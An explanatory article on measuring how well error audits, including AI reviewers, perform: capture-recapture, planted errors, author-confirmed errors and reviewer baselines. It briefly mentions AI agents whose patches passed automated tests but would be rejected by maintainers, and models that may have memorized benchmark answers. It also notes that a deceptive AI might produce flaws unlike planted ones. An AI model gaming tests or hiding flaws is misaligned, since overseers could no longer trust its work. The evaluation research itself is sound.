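The method fits the counting argument. If someone checks every reported error and discards the false alarms, two of the five unknowns disappear, and three free numbers are enough to estimate the other three.

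Without this confirmation, the estimate can be much too high. If each reviewer also reported 10 false alarms that the other did not, the formula would give 70 × 60 / 40 = 105 errors instead of 75. Ecologists have the same problem when they identify animals by DNA. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again.

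An audit can take the place of one reviewer. In the running example, the audit finds 80 real errors and the reviewer finds 70, with 56 in common, so the estimated total is 80 × 70 / 56 = 100, which is the true number. The evaluator would need a reliable check of the 156 records that the audit or the reviewer flagged, but not of the other 844.

#### Easy and hard errors

The formula assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more or less likely to be found by the other. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone to find, so the reviewers overlap heavily on those and the formula overestimates how thorough both are. The counts of 60, 50 and 40 could also arise as follows.

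| | All errors | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 40 | 36 | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Hard errors | 60 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Within each row, the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, but the evaluator who sees only the totals estimates that 5 errors remain when 30 do. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that a model with one fixed chance of detection can be "extremely misleading" if some misprints are harder to find than others. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* makes the same point about Pólya's formula and the direction of its bias.

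If the evaluator can sort the errors by difficulty, applying the formula to each group separately fixes the problem. Here it gives 36 × 40 / 36 = 40 easy errors and 24 × 10 / 4 = 60 hard ones, though the estimate for the hard group would be rough because it depends on only four shared errors. Nobody can directly observe how hard an error is to find, so it is more realistic to sort errors by type, for example into wrong numbers, contradictions and omissions.

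The formula can also overestimate the total if A is good at finding wrong numbers and B at finding omissions, because their findings then overlap little.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, and researchers have recently used it to judge how complete a language model's security audit is. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) identifies dependence between the lists as the method's known point of failure. With a third list, an evaluator can estimate how pairs of lists depend on each other, but only by assuming that no further dependence links all three, which the evaluator can't test from the data. When the same errors are hard for everyone to find, the estimated total is best read as a minimum.

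## Planted errors and outside confirmation

Reviewers may all miss the same hard-to-see errors, and comparing their lists won't reveal them. An evaluator who plants an error knows it is there even if no reviewer finds it. People outside the evaluation can also confirm an error, for instance when an author admits a mistake or a software project fixes a security flaw.

### Planting errors to measure recall

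When evaluators plant errors, they know how many there are, so they can measure an audit's recall on those errors without searching the rest of the work for others. If they plant 50 errors and the audit flags 40 of them, its recall on the planted errors is 80%.

Planted errors can also show that an audit's approval means little. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked data that a person had extracted from 10 documents on planning and health. The model judged the data accurate and suggested minor changes, and a second person also found no significant errors. The researchers then introduced 39 deliberate errors, including wrong dates, random sentences, and entries swapped between columns or between documents. The model found 2 of them (5%, 95% confidence interval 1% to 17%), even though its new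 instructions stressed careful comparison with the documents. Its earlier approval was therefore almost no evidence that the data were right. The model dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current audits, but running the same test on any of them takes little effort.

Planting by hand is slow. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, mostly automated it to test AI reviewers of research papers:

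1. A program listed the equations, proofs, claims and experimental passages in which an error could go.
2. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote some of them and explained why each change was wrong.
3. Another program removed changes that did nothing, overlapped or broke the formatting.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed changes that looked like mere typos or were not really errors.
5. The remaining changes went into the paper.

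The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the planted errors. Six models running in the same system found 83.3% between them.

The researchers also checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. If that sample is typical, an audit that flagged all the clearly valid errors and no others would have a measured recall of about 83%, so flawed planting also limits the score. Many of the doubtful cases were small numerical changes, which may partly explain why the best system found only 47% of the local edits to mathematics but 85% of the flaws in experiments.

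Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors generated by models may be the kind that models detect easily, in which case the measured recall would overstate recall on the errors that matter to experts. The fourth step could add to this problem, because an error too subtle for Claude to detect would probably never enter the test. The hand check shows that most of the planted errors are real, but it doesn't show that they resemble the mistakes researchers make.

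### Why planted errors say little about precision

A flag on an unaltered passage may be a false alarm, or it may mark a real error that was already there. Suppose the 1,000 records in the running example contain 100 unknown errors, and the evaluator plants 50 more. The audit, which has 80% recall and 95% specificity, flags 40 planted errors, 80 original errors and about 42 correct records. Measured recall is 80%, which matches the true figure. But if the evaluator counts every flag outside the planted errors as a false alarm, measured precision is about 25%, although true precision is 74%.

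Evaluators can reduce this problem by cleaning the material first. For *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, clinical experts planted 127 errors in 100 of 200 reports, and three readers searched the reports for any others. Their search makes the precision figure more believable, but the figure still depends on what they noticed. The study also ran the audit on 800 real reports that had not yet had a senior review. Two senior radiologists upheld 56.5% of the audit's flags, for a total of 117 real errors. That percentage is a better guide to precision in practice, but the number of errors the audit missed in those reports is unknown.

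#### An answer key that missed an error

Planting one error can accidentally create another. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, planted errors in the logs of AI agents that traded assets or used software tools, then had two language models audit the logs against stated rules. One trading rule capped any single holding at 35% of the portfolio, and another required a record whenever the approved holding differed from the one the agent intended.

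In a typical case, the agent intended a holding of 56% and the log showed that figure as approved, which broke only the first rule. For a harder version, Xue changed the intended holding to 28%. The approved figure now differed from the intended one with no record of a change, so the log broke both rules. The original answer key still listed one error, so an auditor that reported the missing record lost points for a correct finding. At first, Xue had thought the models' recall was lower on these logs because they chose a different reading of the same step.

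Xue then built a new set of 100 cases, each in versions with no errors, one error and two errors. Separately written programs checked every log against all the rules, and Xue included a log in the test only if the violations found exactly matched the answer key. Because the key was complete for those rules, Xue could also measure precision.

| Auditor | Found both errors (100 two-error logs) | Found both and nothing else | Flagged something (100 clean logs) | Precision, all logs |
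|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 78 | 21 | 98 | 15% |
| glm-5 | 23 | 7 | 45 | 20% |

deepseek-v4-pro had far higher recall, but it also flagged almost every clean log, so a user could learn little from its flags.

The number of planted errors per item also affects recall. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, the auditor reported the original violation less often when the log contained a second one, and the median drop across all six was 27 percentage points. A test with one error per document may therefore overstate recall on documents that contain several.

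### Errors that someone outside has confirmed

An author's admission is strong evidence of an error, since authors usually have good reason to deny one. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SPOT from such admissions. They started with withdrawal notices for preprints and comments on PubPeer, a website where people anonymously criticize published papers. They used a language model to select 27,233 comments that pointed to a specific place in a paper. They then removed papers from before 2024 and errors that a reader could not see in the paper itself, which left 273. After requiring an admission from the authors and checking each case by hand, they had 83 papers with 91 errors.

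These are errors that someone noticed, described clearly and got the authors to accept. The mix of errors also depends on what people look for. Duplicated images were so common among the candidates that Son and colleagues had to limit their number.

This selection can make an audit's recall look much higher than it is. Suppose a field's papers contain 40 easy errors and 60 hard ones, and outsiders confirm 90% of the easy errors but only 10% of the hard ones. An audit that finds 95% of the easy errors and 40% of the hard ones has a true recall of 62%, but its recall measured on the 42 confirmed errors is 87%. The bias can also go the other way, because the papers' authors had missed the errors in SPOT and had presumably caught many easier ones before publication.

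The best model that Son and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. To calculate precision, they counted every flag outside the list of 91 errors as false. To check this, experts examined the models' flags on a few papers and found one real error that was not on the list, a surface area in the wrong unit. Son and colleagues concluded that such cases are very unlikely, but a few papers are weak evidence for that.

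#### Recorded security flaws

A code-auditing study shows how wrong that assumption can be. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) tested a program called CREED on 50 functions (short units of code), each containing a flaw from the CVE list, a public register of software vulnerabilities. CREED correctly explained 39 of the 50 recorded flaws, a recall of 78%.

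It also produced 310 findings in total, far more than the recorded flaws could account for. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each function by hand. Of these 50 findings, 23 matched the recorded flaw, 14 described other real vulnerabilities and 13 were false alarms. Precision was 46% counting only the recorded flaws and 74% counting all real vulnerabilities. Developers had already patched 11 of the 14 other vulnerabilities, so more than the researchers' judgment supports most of the increase.

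Using the official record also required some human judgment, because the record confirms that a program has a flaw but does not always show which function contains it. Liu and Böhme used rules to match flaws to functions, then read 60 of the matched functions and discarded 10 that did not contain the flaw.

Liu and Böhme also ran CREED on the repaired version of each function. In 6 of the 39 successful cases, it reported the same flaw after the repair. In those cases it may have been reacting to the general look of the code rather than to the defect.

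#### Answers that models may have seen

Public confirmation has a drawback when testing language models, because they may have seen the answer during training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Liu and Böhme avoided this by using only flaws disclosed after their model's training data ended.

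The risk that a model was trained on the corrections grows as a benchmark ages. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2%. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. These figures aren't comparable with o3's 21.1%, because they cover only one type of error and the grading accepted any logically equivalent description. Many of the corrections had been public for a year or more, so some may have been in the newer model's training data. Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole result, because for one paper the tool constructed a counterexample that disproved a claim behind the main theorem.

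#### Tests and recalculations

A calculation or a software test can also settle whether something is wrong, as Xue's rule checks did. But a test settles only the question it was written to answer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests that come with a code change can be too strict, because programmers write them to validate one particular solution.

Tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looked at patches (proposed code changes) written by AI agents between 2024 and 2025 that had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, sometimes for poor style and sometimes because the patch did not solve the problem. Whether the rejected patches count as wrong depends on whether the standard is the test or the maintainer.

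### Testing the reviewer with known items

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, also tested the maintainers. It gave four maintainers of three projects 296 patches by AI agents and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know who had written which patch, and they accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches.

This gave METR a baseline of 68%. If maintainers would accept 34% of an agent's patches, METR divides that by 68% and reports 50%. The adjustment reduces the average gap between the automated tests and the maintainers from 35 percentage points to 24.

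The maintainers rejected 32% of the old patches, but not all of those rejections were mistakes. Standards may have changed, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. They also rated the average old patch as 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many rejections concerned details. But they may have accepted some patches because they recognized them. The baseline acceptance rate is also imprecise, because with 47 patches its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%.

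Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept one bad patch in ten, the earlier equation for measured precision puts the true share of good patches in this example at 41% instead of 50%. Measuring how often maintainers accept bad patches requires patches known to be bad.

Editors have tested journal reviewers with planted errors. An evaluator can test an audit's second reviewer by mixing planted errors and items known to be correct into the queue. The reviewer's recall on the planted errors and false-alarm rate on the correct items are the two numbers needed to correct the audit's scores.

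The correction needs surprisingly many correct records. Suppose the reviewer in the running example finds 35 of 50 planted errors and flags 4 of 200 correct records. The resulting estimates, 70% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, match the true values, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.8% to 5%. Using those limits in the correction formula produces recall estimates for the audit from 70% to an impossible 134%. With 1,000 correct records and 20 false alarms, the range narrows to 74% to 93%.

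Finding items known to be correct is harder than planting errors, because "known" often means only that earlier reviewers found nothing wrong. Items that a program can check completely, like Xue's logs, are safer. The test items must also look like the rest of the queue, or the expert may treat them with unusual care.

### Audits that are better than their reviewers

When an audit finds errors that the expert would miss, the expert's labels limit the audit's measured score. Even authors, who know the work best, may miss errors. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors before they submitted papers to the computer science conferences STOC and ICML, and one author reported an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months".

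In a survey, 11.6% of the 124 STOC respondents and 35.4% of the 733 ICML respondents said the tool had found significant theoretical errors, defined as errors that took more than an hour to fix. An author who rewrites a proof because of a flag has confirmed the flag about as well as anyone can. The percentages are less reliable, because the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions and authors with something to report may have been more likely to answer. The survey also can't show what the tool missed.

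Researchers who study *scalable oversight*, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly, need material in which the errors are already known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields. Experts marked each solution as correct or flawed and identified the error in most of the flawed ones. An earlier version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason for identifying the errors. In a previous experiment, criticism written by a model had helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries, but on harder material, researchers also need to know whether the criticism is right.

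The experts who made the datasets had an advantage over an expert reviewing the same solutions with no prior information. For one set of science questions, experts wrote the flawed solutions themselves, so they knew where each flaw was. For the medical set, several clinicians contributed to the labels. A single clinician working without help correctly identified the error in 34% of the flawed medical solutions, while the best model did so in 80%. If that clinician's list had been the reference, a perfect audit would have had a measured precision of about 34%.

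The datasets also include programming items in which an argument reaches the right conclusion about a piece of code for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem with the argument in only 40% of these cases, and the human baseline was 26%. An audit with the same kind of faulty reasoning would get full credit if it were scored only on "error" or "no error".

*FindTheFlaws* still depends on experts. They decided which solutions were correct and which questions were clear enough to use, keeping 222 of 319 medical items and 120 of 192 in Lojban, an invented language. When several annotators had described an error in a medical item, scoring used only the main annotator's description, and a language model checked whether the tested model's answer matched it. Recchia and colleagues also caution that deliberately introduced flaws may differ from those a deceptive AI would produce.

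It can be unclear where an error begins even when both the correct and the flawed solution are known. When o3 received both versions of the science solutions, its description of the first error matched the expert author's in 78.5% of cases. Some mismatches were probably o3's mistakes, but others may reflect real ambiguity. An audit that placed the start of the error at a different but defensible point would lose credit for an error it had found.
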